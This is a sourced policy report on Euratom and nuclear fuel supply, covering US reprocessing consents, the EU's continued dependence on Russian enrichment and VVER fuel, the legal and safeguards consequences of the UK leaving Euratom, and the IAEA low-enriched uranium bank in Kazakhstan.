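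Both descriptions are defensible, but they differ on when Washington could suspend its approval. Clinton said it could if reprocessing no longer met the criteria in American law, including those on safeguards and physical protection. The European Commission said suspension required objective evidence of a fundamental breach of non-proliferation rules, or a serious and direct threat to a plant's safeguards or physical protection. The Commission had also secured an article to stop Congress from changing the terms through new legislation. The agreement forbids suspension for commercial advantage or because the two sides disagree about reprocessing.

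Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (2022) sets out the American legal objection to approvals of this kind. It argues that Congress wanted consent rights to be secured by the government, "not given away for the long-term". The objection is a serious one, because nobody in 1996 could judge how much warning a plant would provide in 2020. Clinton defended the approvals by saying that Europe's non-proliferation record was impeccable, that all its members were close allies or friends, and that American officials had found the approvals lawful.

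The agreement's initial term ended in April 2026. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, it then renews for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' written notice. Neither side is known to have done so, so the agreement has almost certainly been extended to April 2031. Kerr and Nikitin's guide, dated 3 September 2026, still lists the agreement with its automatic renewals and mentions no termination. The guide gives 12 April 2026 as the expiry date, but it also keeps the original expiry dates of other renewable agreements, such as 2023 for Turkey's. Britain has had its own agreement with the United States since leaving the Euratom one.

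### What the members gained as a bloc

Countries could get American permission in advance without belonging to a bloc. Japan negotiated alone. From 1978 it sought American approval for shipments of spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing, until a revised agreement in 1988 gave it thirty years' advance consent. Finland, Norway and Sweden also obtained long-term approvals. In its 2008 agreement with India, the United States even consented to the reprocessing of American fuel, provided India built a new plant under IAEA safeguards.

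Euratom mainly gained time. Its members reprocessed American fuel without a veto until the end of 1995. They could do this only as a bloc, because Congress had allowed yearly extensions only for groups of nations. The members also got stronger protection against suspension and changes in American law. The new agreement replaced the separate ones that Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden had with Washington, and the European Commission considered its terms better.

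The bloc's position also had drawbacks. In 1978 the eight governments willing to talk shared the risk created by France's refusal, and research reactors in other countries were the most exposed. Members also benefited unevenly, since France and Britain earned money by reprocessing foreign fuel, while a member without such plants gained mainly from uninterrupted supplies.

The dispute gave utilities a reason to buy enrichment in Europe, because American consent rights came with American material. It did not start European enrichment, since the jointly owned companies Urenco and Eurodif both predated the Act. By April 1978 Europe already got about half its power-station uranium from sources other than the United States, and in 1995 the European Commission said that the Union was "no longer dependent" on the United States in the nuclear sector. But changing supplier did not remove the conditions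 on fuel Europe had already used, and 31% of the 341 tonnes of plutonium in the Union in 1994, or about 106 tonnes, was still under American conditions.

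## Why does Europe still depend on Russian enrichment?

In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian plants still did more than a fifth of the enrichment that EU utilities bought. One reason is that nineteen of the EU's reactors are VVERs, a Soviet design whose fuel long came from one Russian maker. Utilities with other reactors could buy their enrichment elsewhere, but Russia sells it cheaply and has more capacity than any other country. The Euratom Supply Agency can refuse contracts for Russian enrichment, and it used that power to limit Russian material in the 1990s, but it could not supply a substitute.

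### What the percentages measure

Rosatom, the state company that runs Russia's nuclear industry and keeps a fuel reserve for other countries at Angarsk, sells Europe several products. According to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Market observatory*, Russia provided 22.55% of the enrichment European utilities received in 2025, 15.98% of the natural uranium, and 24.40% of the conversion, the chemical step that turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need. These shares cannot be added together, because a Russian plant may enrich uranium from a Canadian mine.

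| Russian deliveries to EU utilities | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment (million SWU) | 4.65 (38%) | 2.45 (24%) | 2.74 (23%) |
| Natural uranium (tonnes) | 3,419 (23%) | 2,185 (16%) | 2,346 (16%) |
| Conversion (tonnes of uranium) | 3,543 (26–27%) | 2,977 (22%) | 3,233 (24%) |

The 2023 figures come from *Ending European Union imports of Russian uranium* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, and vaee's *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*, which gives the lower share for conversion. CATF's *Diversifying nuclear energy supply chains* (2025) puts Russia's share of natural uranium at 20% in 2021, and a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) puts its share of enrichment at 30% in 2022.

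Dependence grew at first after the invasion, because operators of VVER reactors feared a cut-off and stocked up on the only fuel they could use. NucNet reported that this raised deliveries of Russian enrichment by 22% and conversion by 30% in 2022. According to Bruegel, imports of finished Russian fuel rose from 314 tonnes in 2022 to 573 tonnes in 2023. Some of the fall in 2024 probably happened because operators had already filled their stores. Russia delivered more enrichment in 2025 than in 2024, but its share fell because total deliveries grew by 17%.

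Eurostat, the Union's statistical office, recorded €163.5 million of enriched uranium imports from Russia in the first four months of 2026, up from €20.7 million a year earlier. These customs figures measure the value of what crosses the border, whoever ends up using it. In S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026), Tim Yeo of the New Nuclear Watch Institute, a pro-nuclear group, pointed out that April accounted for about 55% of the total and France for about 86% of April's imports, so French imports in that one month made up nearly half of the four-month figure. A Moscow analyst considered the jump a temporary anomaly, though Russian state media took it as proof that Europe could not do without Russia.

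### Reactors built for Russian fuel

The 19 VVERs are in Czechia (six), Slovakia (five), Hungary (four), Bulgaria (two) and Finland (two). They provide 11 of the Union's 97 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. Their fuel assemblies are hexagonal, and TVEL, Rosatom's fuel subsidiary, long supplied nearly all of them. TVEL sells finished assemblies, so an operator that buys from it usually buys the uranium, conversion and enrichment too.

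A reactor operator needs more than fuel of the right shape to change supplier. *From Nuclear Spring to Fuel-Cycle Bottlenecks* (Szegedi, 2026) describes the process. The operator first recalculates how the core will behave with the new fuel, using methods that the national safety regulator accepts. This analysis covers the geometry of the fuel rods, the behaviour of their metal cladding, heat limits, and the arrangement of old and new assemblies in the core. The new maker must prove the quality of its manufacturing. The operator then loads a few test assemblies and monitors them over time before asking to load more. The national authority, Euratom and the IAEA also need to fit the new fuel into their safeguards accounts.

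Rosatom could always try out a new fuel design in Russia's own VVERs. Western fuel makers have no VVERs at home, so they depend on a customer willing to be the first to use a new design. Even small changes take time. When the Hungarian plant at Paks adopted a modified Russian assembly, the regulator required limited loading and tests before it approved wider use.

The American company Westinghouse makes VVER fuel in Sweden with the Spanish company Enusa, and has supplied Ukrainian plants for years. By April 2025 it also had contracts or agreements with VVER operators in Slovakia, Czechia, Finland and Bulgaria, according to Bruegel.

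Sources disagree about how far Hungary has moved away from Russian fuel. According to the Supply Agency's annual report for 2025, quoted in World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* (2026), every VVER operator in the Union had secured an alternative supply contract by the end of that year. Szegedi, who interviewed experts in Hungary, found that Paks had no substantive contract with its intended supplier, the French company Framatome, and that licensing had not begun. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of contract, since a framework agreement can exist before anyone orders fuel. According to the Agency's own market page, some countries have signed and others are still negotiating, which is a more cautious claim than the one in its report.

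A reactor can keep using Russian fuel after its operator signs a contract with another supplier. Digges (2026), in *Urenco expands, Europe moves unevenly away from Rosatom*, writes that Slovakia is switching more slowly than Finland or Czechia. The new fourth reactor at Slovakia's Mochovce plant, loaded with fuel in 2026, will start on Russian assemblies while Westinghouse and Framatome finish licensing theirs. Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant still needs exemptions from European sanctions to import some Russian equipment, so new fuel alone would not end its ties to Russia.

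Framatome plans to make VVER fuel at Lingen in Germany under a licence from Rosatom's subsidiary TVEL, which would also supply parts. Europe would import fewer finished assemblies, but Bruegel warns that Rosatom could keep technical influence through the licence. German authorities approved the project in the summer of 2026. In September, *EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that the environmental group BUND had sued to revoke the permit.

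### Utilities that had a choice

The VVERs account for only part of the Russian enrichment. Fuel loaded into all EU reactors in 2025 contained 9.1 million SWU. If the VVERs used a share in line with their capacity, they needed about 1.0 million SWU, less than two fifths of the 2.74 million that Russia delivered. This estimate is rough because VVER operators may still have been adding to their stocks, but it suggests that much of the Russian enrichment went to utilities whose reactors can use fuel from several makers.

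Those utilities were buying from the largest supplier in the world. Russia can produce more than 27 million SWU a year. Western plants can produce about 25.3 million in total, and Szegedi, citing the Supply Agency, reports that this is more than 9 million short of what Western reactors need. Plants in the European Union could meet the Union's own demand, but they also supply customers abroad. Digges reports that Urenco's European plants cover up to 40% of American demand. If European utilities all bought from plants in the Union, the shortage would move to the United States.

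Europe also depends on Russian enrichment because Western companies had little reason to build centrifuges during the decades when cheaper Russian enrichment was available. Prices for conversion and enrichment almost tripled between February 2022 and December 2023, according to an EU policy document on EU Monitor. That made new plants more attractive, but their owners still wanted long-term orders before committing the money.

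Bruegel expected Urenco to add 1.8 million SWU of capacity inside and outside the Union, and the French company Orano to add 2.5 million. Together that is about two thirds of the 6.6 million SWU that the Union and the United States were buying from Russia. New enrichment capacity takes five to seven years to build. Conversion may hold Europe back for longer, because the Union has one large conversion plant, in France, and its present output doesn't quite meet the needs of EU reactors.

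Utilities could reduce their need for enrichment sooner by using more natural uranium. In 2025, European utilities asked their enrichers to leave an average of 0.20% uranium-235 in the tails. At that level, a kilogram of 4.5% fuel takes 8.4 kg of natural uranium and 7.7 SWU, compared with 9.2 kg and 6.9 SWU at 0.25%. Using about 10% more uranium therefore reduces the enrichment work by 11%. Szegedi cites an estimate that the Union could replace Russian enrichment in this way with an extra 1,900 tonnes of natural uranium a year. He regards this as a temporary measure, because the Union would still lack the enrichment plants it needs and would have to import the extra uranium.

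### Why control of contracts was not enough

The Supply Agency foresaw the danger of relying on one source. Besides its limit of about a quarter on natural uranium from the former Soviet republics, it tried in the 1990s to hold Russian enrichment to just under a fifth of utilities' needs. In the case brought by the German utility Lippe-Ems, the Court found that nothing in the Treaty stops the Agency from limiting purchases from a group of countries, and that it has "a broad discretion" in such decisions, according to the Agency's *Annual Report 1999*.

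In practice the limits were loose. A utility could use more than a year's share at once and make up for it later. Contracts signed before the policy began did not count, and neither did Russian uranium bought together with European uranium. In 1999 the former Soviet republics supplied 35% of the natural uranium delivered to utilities, well above a quarter, but only 26% of what reactors loaded that year, so whether the utilities kept to the limit depended on the measure.

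The limits also covered only purchases by utilities. Traders could import as much as they liked, and between 1992 and 1999 they and others brought in 96,700 tonnes, of which EU utilities took 38,100.

More important for the VVERs, the Treaty protected contracts that companies had signed before their country joined the Community. Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary joined in 2004 and Bulgaria in 2007, all with reactors that ran on Russian fuel. The Agency could not cap deliveries under these earlier contracts.

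European governments also restricted imports. In 1994 they made an unpublished agreement on quotas for imported uranium, the Corfu Declaration. The quotas were meant to limit Russian supply, but the United States also objected to them. NEI Magazine's *USA calls for release of uranium agreement* reports that the United States demanded at the World Trade Organisation that the Union hand over the text, and claimed that the agreement closed 80% of the European market for enriched uranium to imports.

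By 2025 Russia's share of enrichment was above the old ceiling. Its deliveries that year equalled 30% of the enrichment in the fuel that reactors loaded. Russia supplied a smaller share of natural uranium than in 1999, when it accounted for 27% of deliveries, but the share from the former Soviet republics as a group had risen to 47%, mainly because of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

The Agency's veto works best when the buyer has another supplier. Lippe-Ems could replace Russian uranium at a higher price. But if the Agency had refused a VVER operator's Russian contract before a regulator had licensed another fuel, the operator would have had to shut down its reactor once its stock ran out. The Agency's first duty is to ensure a regular supply, so it had strong reason to sign. Community ownership did not help either, because owning the uranium already in Europe does not entitle the Community to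 future deliveries.

Reserves might have given Europe more time to replace Russian enrichment. Article 72 of the Treaty allows the Agency to build up commercial stocks and the Commission to order emergency ones, but the Council must approve the financing. A year's natural uranium for EU reactors, about 11,800 tonnes, would have cost €1.6 billion at the average long-term price in 2025, excluding enrichment. The Agency, which has 17 staff according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency*, leaves stocks to the utilities. In 1999 it recommended that they keep at least a year's worth, but noted that competition in the electricity market was pushing them to hold less.

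The utilities have since built large reserves with their own money. At the end of 2025 they owned 42,500 tonnes of natural uranium or its equivalent in other forms, enough for more than three reloads on average, and every utility had enough for at least one. A VVER operator needs its share as finished assemblies, because a reactor can't use natural uranium until it has been made into fuel that fits.

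The Agency's record is harder to defend where utilities had a choice. It could legally have limited their purchases of Russian enrichment, and European plants could have supplied the enrichment instead if enough customers had committed to them in time. But the Agency reviews one contract at a time and cannot order a company to build a plant. A strict cap would also have raised utilities' costs long before 2022, at a time when many governments saw Russia as a reliable supplier. According to the Euratom Supply Agency, its advisory committee revived its working group on security of supply in June 2026.

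### A phase-out still in preparation

The Commission set out a roadmap for ending imports of Russian energy on 6 May 2025. It promised trade measures on Russian enriched uranium, "most likely levies or tariffs", and expected to announce them that June (Rinaldi, 2025, *Imported Russian uranium to face trade measures, EU Commission says*). It also planned to restrict new contracts for Russian nuclear material that need the Supply Agency's signature.

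June passed without a proposal, but the Council gave final approval to the Union's law on Russian gas on 26 January 2026. A day later a Commission spokeswoman, Anna-Kaisa Itkonen, said work on nuclear products was under way but "somewhat more complicated", and gave no date, according to UNN's *EU prepares ban on Russian nuclear products*. She gave much the same answer on 23 July when a journalist asked about the German permit for Lingen, according to Mail.ru's *В ЕС признали сложность отказа от российского ядерного топлива*.

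Part of the difficulty is legal, because some contracts with Rosatom run into the 2030s and a utility that stopped buying could owe damages. Bruegel therefore recommends an embargo, which would let utilities claim that the law prevents them from fulfilling their contracts. The embargo would cover enriched uranium first, because Europe has stocks of it, and VVER fuel later, with waivers for countries that could not manage without Russian supplies. Bruegel admits that announcing this might lead Russia to cut off supplies at once. A tariff would be gentler, but it would leave the contracts in force and raise prices for utilities that cannot switch suppliers.

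The members also stand to lose different things. Hungary and Slovakia have resisted most strongly and warn of the risks to their energy systems, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting in Lenta.ua's *EU does not want to give up Russian nuclear technology*. Rosatom is building new reactors for Hungary, which had blocked sanctions on Russia. In France, Orano would gain customers from a ban, but Framatome relies on TVEL's licence for its VVER fuel. Rosatom also has a monopoly on part of the process for recycling uranium from spent fuel. Urenco would also gain from a ban, but much of its new investment responds to American demand. In June 2026 it announced a further 2.1 million SWU of yearly capacity in New Mexico by 2036.

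Ukraine wants the Union to act sooner, though its energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, accepts that an immediate ban is impossible. In June 2026 he called for a gradual ban and argued that even the first step would show Russia that it was losing the European market. *Shmyhal calls on EU to phase out Russian nuclear fuel* (2026) reports his claim that the trade brings Russia about €200 billion. This cannot be a yearly figure, because the Union imported just over €700 million of Russian uranium products in 2024, out of €22 billion spent on Russian energy. Since the sums are small, the stronger argument for a ban is that Russia could use the supply as leverage, as it did with gas.

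The United States and Britain have both legislated bans. The American ban applies fully from 2028, to give companies time to build other capacity. In 2025, Russia still provided 26% of the enrichment bought by American utilities, according to the EIA, the government's energy statistics office. Digges cites an expert at Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, who thinks the Americans will replace Russia mainly with Urenco's help. If so, European utilities that stop buying from Russia later may find that American customers have already reserved much of the new capacity.

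By late November 2026, the Commission was still not known to have proposed a nuclear measure, and importing Russian enriched uranium remained legal. Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026) reports that the Union's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said that month that Brussels would go ahead with its ban on Russian gas regardless of the outcome of peace talks between the United States and Russia.

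## What happened to the material when the United Kingdom left?

Britain is the only member state that has left Euratom. At 11 pm on 31 December 2020, Euratom gave up its title to civil enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and ownership passed to the companies and public bodies that already had the right to use the material. The material stayed where it was. British inspectors replaced Euratom's, and new agreements with the IAEA and supplier countries replaced those made through Euratom.

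### One notice for two treaties

In January 2017 the government revealed, in the notes to its bill on leaving the European Union, that Britain would also leave Euratom. The two organisations are legally separate, but Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty applies the EU's withdrawal clause to Euratom. Peers (2017), in *The UK Brexits Euratom*, explained that the article could mean either that a state may leave one organisation and stay in the other, or that it must leave both.

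Peers preferred the second reading because Article 106a also applies 95 other EU articles to Euratom, and many of them concern institutions that the EU and Euratom share. If Britain had left only the EU, it would still have had members of the European Parliament, a commissioner and judges. The other governments could have amended the Treaty to avoid this, but Peers found it hard to imagine that they would.

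Ministers also made an argument from British law. David Davis, the minister in charge of leaving the EU, told Parliament that a 2008 Act had defined EU membership to include Euratom, according to World Nuclear News' *UK government charts legal route out of Euratom*. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Fallout from Euratom scare stories shouldn't be allowed to derail Brexit* notes that some lawyers disagreed, including in evidence to a House of Commons committee.

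The government had political reasons not to test whether the UK could leave the EU but stay in Euratom. The Euratom Treaty requires members to open nuclear jobs to one another's specialists and gives the European Court of Justice jurisdiction over some nuclear matters. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, points out that both obligations crossed the government's "red lines" on migration and the Court. The nuclear industry would have preferred to stay in Euratom or become an associate member. On 29 March 2017 the government gave notice to leave both the EU and Euratom.

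If Britain had left Euratom without making new arrangements, it would no longer have been covered by Euratom's inspections or nuclear agreements with other countries. Suppliers such as the United States and Canada export nuclear material only under such agreements, which require safeguards. According to the business department's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (BEIS, 2018), nuclear power stations, which supplied about 20% of Britain's electricity, could have run until they used up their fuel but could not have imported more.

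The Community's ownership of the material would also have been in doubt. Article 86 covers only material under Euratom safeguards, so Euratom's ownership would arguably have ended when the inspections did, but it was unclear who would own the material after that.

### Title without the material moving

In July 2017 the UK government proposed that whoever had the right to use the material should become its owner, whether they were in Britain, the EU or elsewhere. The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* largely adopted this proposal. Under Article 83, the material in Britain stopped being Community property at the end of the transition period and became the property of those with the right to use it. They already bore the changes in its value, so they paid nothing for it.

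The Community also gave up its title to material in Britain that belongs to EU governments or companies, but in this case it kept the powers that came with the title. It can still conclude the contracts for supplying the material to anyone in Britain or outside the EU, and can require the holder to deposit it with the Supply Agency or in a store that the Commission can supervise. The holder also needs an export permit from its own country before sending the material outside the EU. A final clause preserves "any other rights" that ownership gave the Community under the Euratom Treaty.

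The exception's stated purpose is to protect the common supply policy and the nuclear common market, including the level of safeguards on the material. If the Community could keep an owner's rights without the title, the title can't have been essential to those rights. But the Community now exercises them in Britain, a non-member country, and depends on Britain to keep its side of the agreement.

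The other nuclear articles are more practical:

| Subject | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Britain runs a system as effective, and as broad in coverage, as Euratom's |
| Conditions set by other countries | Britain honours them for items already on its territory, or agrees alternatives with the country concerned |
| Euratom's safeguards equipment in Britain | Britain becomes the owner and pays the value recorded in the EU's 2020 accounts |
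| British spent fuel and waste stored in the EU | Britain keeps ultimate responsibility |

Britain also wanted supply contracts with European companies to remain valid without new approvals, since the Supply Agency and the Commission had already approved them. The nuclear articles don't provide for this. The Institute for Government reported that the Agency would reassess the contracts it had co-signed.

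### One can of Swedish plutonium

Sellafield, in north-west England, stores plutonium that British plants separated from spent fuel, some of it foreign. In July 2014 the government announced that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) would take ownership of about 800 kg of material from a Swedish utility and about 140 kg from a German owner. *UK decision to take over foreign plutonium raises safeguards questions* (Lowry and Schneider, 2014) describes this as a transfer of title. But the Community already had title, so the NDA could acquire only the right of use and whatever private title can exist beside the Community's.

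Suppose that one can of the Swedish plutonium is in a Sellafield store. Its legal position changed twice:

| Period | Right of use | Community title | Main inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the 2014 deal | Swedish utility | Yes | Euratom |
| After the deal, until the end of 2020 | NDA | Yes | Euratom |
| Since 2021 | NDA, now as full owner | No | British regulator |

Britain formally left Euratom on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules continued to apply to the material during the transition period.

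If the Swedish utility had not made the 2014 deal, it would have become the can's full owner in 2021, and the Community would have kept its special powers. For example, the utility would have needed Swedish permission to send the can from Sellafield to Japan. The Community could also have required the utility to deposit the plutonium in a store supervised by the Commission. Because the Commission no longer supervises British stores, this would probably have meant shipping the plutonium out of the country, which Britain would have had to allow.

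The can will probably move for an unrelated reason. Sellafield plans to start a plant in 2028 that will treat or repackage plutonium before it goes into a newer long-term store. According to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, Britain and the IAEA have agreed to put that store under IAEA safeguards, so that the amount of plutonium the agency covers stays the same.

### Building a national inspectorate

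The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 gave ministers power to create a domestic safeguards system, and regulations in 2019 set out its rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated safety and security at nuclear sites, became responsible for safeguards too. Operators now send it the design information and material accounts they used to send to the Commission, and ONR converts the accounts into the IAEA's format and forwards them.

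The new rules largely followed Euratom's. The main addition was a requirement that operators write and follow an "accountancy and control plan" describing how they keep track of their material. The Commission had only recommended such plans. BEIS wanted operators to take more responsibility for their own systems instead of carrying out detailed instructions.

Britain signed two new agreements with the IAEA in June 2018, and they took effect as soon as Euratom's rules ended. The first lets the agency inspect facilities it selects from a British list, and the second is an additional protocol. The text of the first, published by the IAEA, allows Britain to remove facilities from the list or withdraw material for national security reasons if it notifies the agency. Britain also had a military exemption inside Euratom.

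Separate cooperation agreements now cover Britain's nuclear trade with the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Euratom. The Euratom agreement is independent of the wider trade deal between Britain and the EU, so British companies still have a legal basis for nuclear trade with their former partners. But Britain now buys and sells from outside the Community and no longer votes on its rules.

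In 2018 the government expected the transition to start on 30 March 2019, but ONR planned to meet only the IAEA's standards by then and expected to need until January 2021 to match Euratom's. If Britain had left without an agreement in March 2019, its inspections would have been less thorough than Euratom's for about 21 months. Britain did not leave until January 2020, and Euratom inspectors worked there until the end of that year while ONR recruited and trained its own.

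### What independence cost

BEIS estimated that ONR would spend about £28 million preparing, partly on inspectors and a new computer system. Running the system would then cost about £9.5 million a year, plus £0.9 million for IAEA inspections that the Euratom budget had previously covered.

Britain had paid less for safeguards as a member of Euratom because other countries covered part of the cost. It used about 26% of Euratom's inspection days, mainly because its plants were large and complicated, but contributed about 13% of the EU budget. On that basis, Euratom was spending £8.1 million a year on safeguards in Britain, and Britain was paying about £4 million. Leaving added about £6.4 million a year to the public cost of safeguards, which is small for an industry of this size.

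BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020) later estimated ONR's costs at £123 million for the ten years from April 2022. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier one because it includes inflation and a 20% allowance for optimism bias. The later estimate is based on 7,242 working days a year, or about 33 full-time staff working 220 days each, which is in line with ONR's earlier estimate of 30 to 35 staff.

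The government paid for the first 15 months, and since April 2022 operators have paid most of the cost through fees. BEIS expected three publicly owned operators to pay £74 million of the £123 million, including £59 million from Sellafield, so the state would still bear 60% of the cost.

Operators' own costs may have been higher than expected. BEIS had predicted a total of £1.3 million over ten years for all businesses combined. In DESNZ's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023), most respondents who gave a figure had each spent between £400,000 and £900,000 in two and a half years. DESNZ cautioned that some respondents may have included the new fees in their figures.

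### What the evidence shows about the new system

The 2023 review called the regulations "broadly successful". When it asked operators and ONR whether the system matched Euratom's coverage and effectiveness, 55% answered "moderately successful" and 33% "very successful". Those were probably only five and three respondents, because every percentage in the survey fits a group of nine. The respondents were also the regulator and the companies it regulates, so they were not independent. Stronger evidence of success is that the IAEA could still reach its safeguards conclusions for Britain in 2021 and 2022.

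Operators complained most about the accountancy and control plans, which took more staff time than they had expected. Some thought ONR's demands were inconsistent or out of proportion. The review also found that some reporting deadlines were too late for Britain to meet its international obligations. For example, operators had to give at least seven days' notice of exports, but ONR needed 15. The government amended the regulations in July 2026, more than two years after the review. ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026) says the changes include new reporting deadlines, IAEA forms for design information and clearer enforcement powers.

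In 2025 ONR carried out 20 on-site inspections and asked for improvements after two of them. It also assessed 11 sets of documents and found gaps in two, both accountancy and control plans. ONR said the operators were fixing the problems. It checked more than a thousand accounting reports, containing about half a million lines of data. Some of the reports it sent to the IAEA differed from the sites' records, which ONR attributed to converting between British and IAEA formats. The IAEA raised no significant concern about how ONR had arranged its inspections.

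Twenty inspections is a modest number for a country with 67 material balance areas at its main nuclear sites and more than 130 small holders, such as universities. Most of the small holders cannot have had a visit that year. The IAEA made 31 inspections, but only at four facilities on two sites.

At other civil sites, the safeguards inspectors now normally work for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a British public body. Euratom's inspectors answered to the Commission, so the British government could not direct them and other member states did not have to rely on its word. Since August 2026 ONR's sponsor in government has been the energy department, which is also responsible for nuclear power policy. Independent inspection matters less for proliferation in Britain, as in France, because both countries already have nuclear weapons.

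### How a hostile departure would differ

Britain wanted to keep trading, so it had good reason to accept safeguards as strict as Euratom's. It announced its plans for title to the material more than three years before the transfer and let Euratom's inspectors keep working until its own were ready. The Community lost little by giving up its title, because it had never possessed the material.

A hostile government could refuse to negotiate, exclude the inspectors and pass a law declaring the material its own. The Community could still claim ownership, but the country's courts would have to apply that law. Rights like those the Community kept over EU-held plutonium in Britain would have no practical effect without the government's cooperation. Moving the material out beforehand would also be difficult. The Commission has to return deposited plutonium on request, and giving notice to leave does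 not breach the safeguards rules, so the Commission could not confiscate material on that ground.

Trade would give the Community more leverage than ownership would. The Community and its partners could stop supplying fuel, equipment and services, which would eventually close most countries' reactors. But this would take longer if a country had large fuel stocks or its own enrichment plant, and it would not affect plutonium the country already held.

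The IAEA would then be the main safeguard. A departing country without nuclear weapons would still have to accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would need a new agreement to replace the one it shared with Euratom. Britain signed its agreements two and a half years before they took effect. A hostile government could delay signing, which would leave a gap in inspections just when its neighbours were most worried. If it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well, that treaty would no longer require it to accept inspectors or ban it from making a bomb.

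## What does a fuel bank promise, and how would a country draw on it?

A fuel bank holds a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) that a country can buy if its usual supply fails for political reasons. It is meant to give countries that fear such a cut-off an alternative to building their own enrichment plants. The IAEA has owned one in Kazakhstan since 2019, and Russia keeps another at Angarsk in Siberia. A buyer must have a clean safeguards record, must have failed to find uranium elsewhere and must pay the full price. It then receives a uranium compound that a factory still has to turn into fuel.

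### Stocks, guarantees and backup contracts

Eisenhower's proposed store of nuclear material was never created, and studies of international fuel reserves in the 1970s and 1980s did not lead to any. Interest returned in October 2003, when the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new system that would guarantee countries reactor fuel and make nuclear weapons harder to obtain. Governments, companies and a non-governmental organisation made about a dozen proposals between 2005 and 2007, according to the United Nations study *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011).

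The proposals differ in what a buyer can rely on when its supplier stops delivering. With a physical stock, the uranium already exists and only has to be released and moved. With a supplier's guarantee, a government promises in advance not to stop a particular sale. With a backup contract, other enrichment companies agree to take over the deliveries, and their governments agree to let them. A stock is the most expensive, because somebody has to buy the uranium and look after it. A guarantee costs almost nothing, but the buyer has to trust the government that gave it.

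In June 2007 ElBaradei suggested using these assurances in sequence, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). Countries would buy on the market first. If politics interrupted a sale, enrichment companies and their governments would honour backup commitments, and if those failed, the IAEA would release LEU from a reserve. The reserve could be "virtual", meaning that governments would promise the uranium without setting it aside.

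### Who owns the bank in Kazakhstan and who paid for it

The IAEA's bank began in September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million for a stock of LEU. The offer required the IAEA's board to approve the plan and member states to add $100 million or uranium of the same value, both by a 2008 deadline. The board could not agree in time, so ElBaradei asked for an extension, and NTI eventually moved the deadline to September 2011. The board approved the bank on 3 December 2010.

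The IAEA lists the other donors as the United States ($49 million), the European Union (up to €25 million), the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait ($10 million each), Norway ($5 million) and Kazakhstan ($400,000, plus hosting the bank). Contributions from all donors total about $150 million, and none of the money comes from the IAEA's regular budget.

It is less clear how long the money will last. In 2015 the IAEA said the money would cover the first ten years of operation, but the agency now says at least 20. *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an IAEA article by Jawerth, says it covers estimated costs until 2036. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the agency keeps the price it paid for the uranium secret. World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank* reports that the agency withheld the price to avoid disturbing market prices.

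The French company Orano sent 32 cylinders of uranium, which reached the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan on 17 October 2019. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered another 28 on 10 December, after a Russian plant had enriched the company's uranium. All 60 are in an 880-square-metre warehouse that the Ulba plant owns and manages.

The IAEA's rights come from an agreement with Kazakhstan signed in August 2015, reproduced in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). The IAEA owns its uranium much more fully than Euratom owns fissile material, because nobody else has a standing right to use the uranium and the agency can sell it. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the stock, or obstruct its movement. Kazakh officials need the director general's consent to enter the bank,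 except for safety and security inspections and emergencies.

Kazakhstan pays for the storage, including electricity, heating and its own staff, and the IAEA contributes one euro a year. The IAEA pays for the uranium and its transport. If Kazakhstan broke the agreement and the bank had to leave the country, Kazakhstan would pay for the move. Three arbitrators would settle any dispute that Kazakhstan and the IAEA could not resolve by negotiation.

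These are strong legal rights, but the uranium is in a Kazakh plant with Kazakh guards, and the IAEA has no force of its own to remove it. But Kazakhstan has reasons to keep its word. It gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and as the world's largest uranium producer it benefits from a reputation for reliability. The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives a year's notice. Either side had until the end of January 2026 to prevent the first renewal.

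### How much 90 tonnes is

The IAEA puts the stock at 90 tonnes, but its publications differ on what the figure measures. Jawerth writes of 90 tonnes of LEU, while the IAEA's general page on the bank lists 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use. Uranium makes up about 68% of that compound's weight, so if the 90 tonnes is uranium hexafluoride, the bank holds about 61 tonnes of uranium.

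A large, 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. The stock is enough for three yearly reloads if the stock figure is the weight of hexafluoride, or four and a half if it is the weight of the uranium alone. Jawerth estimates that it is enough for three reloads, or one complete core for a new reactor.

About 440 power reactors were operating worldwide in 2021. If each needed one such reload a year, three reloads would be 0.7% of yearly demand, or about two and a half days' worth. Four and a half would be 1%. This is a rough estimate, because many reactors are smaller than 1,000 megawatts and some use natural uranium. The figure for enrichment work is similar. Three reloads take about 438,000 separative work units (SWU), or 0.8% of what Russian and Western plants can produce in a year.

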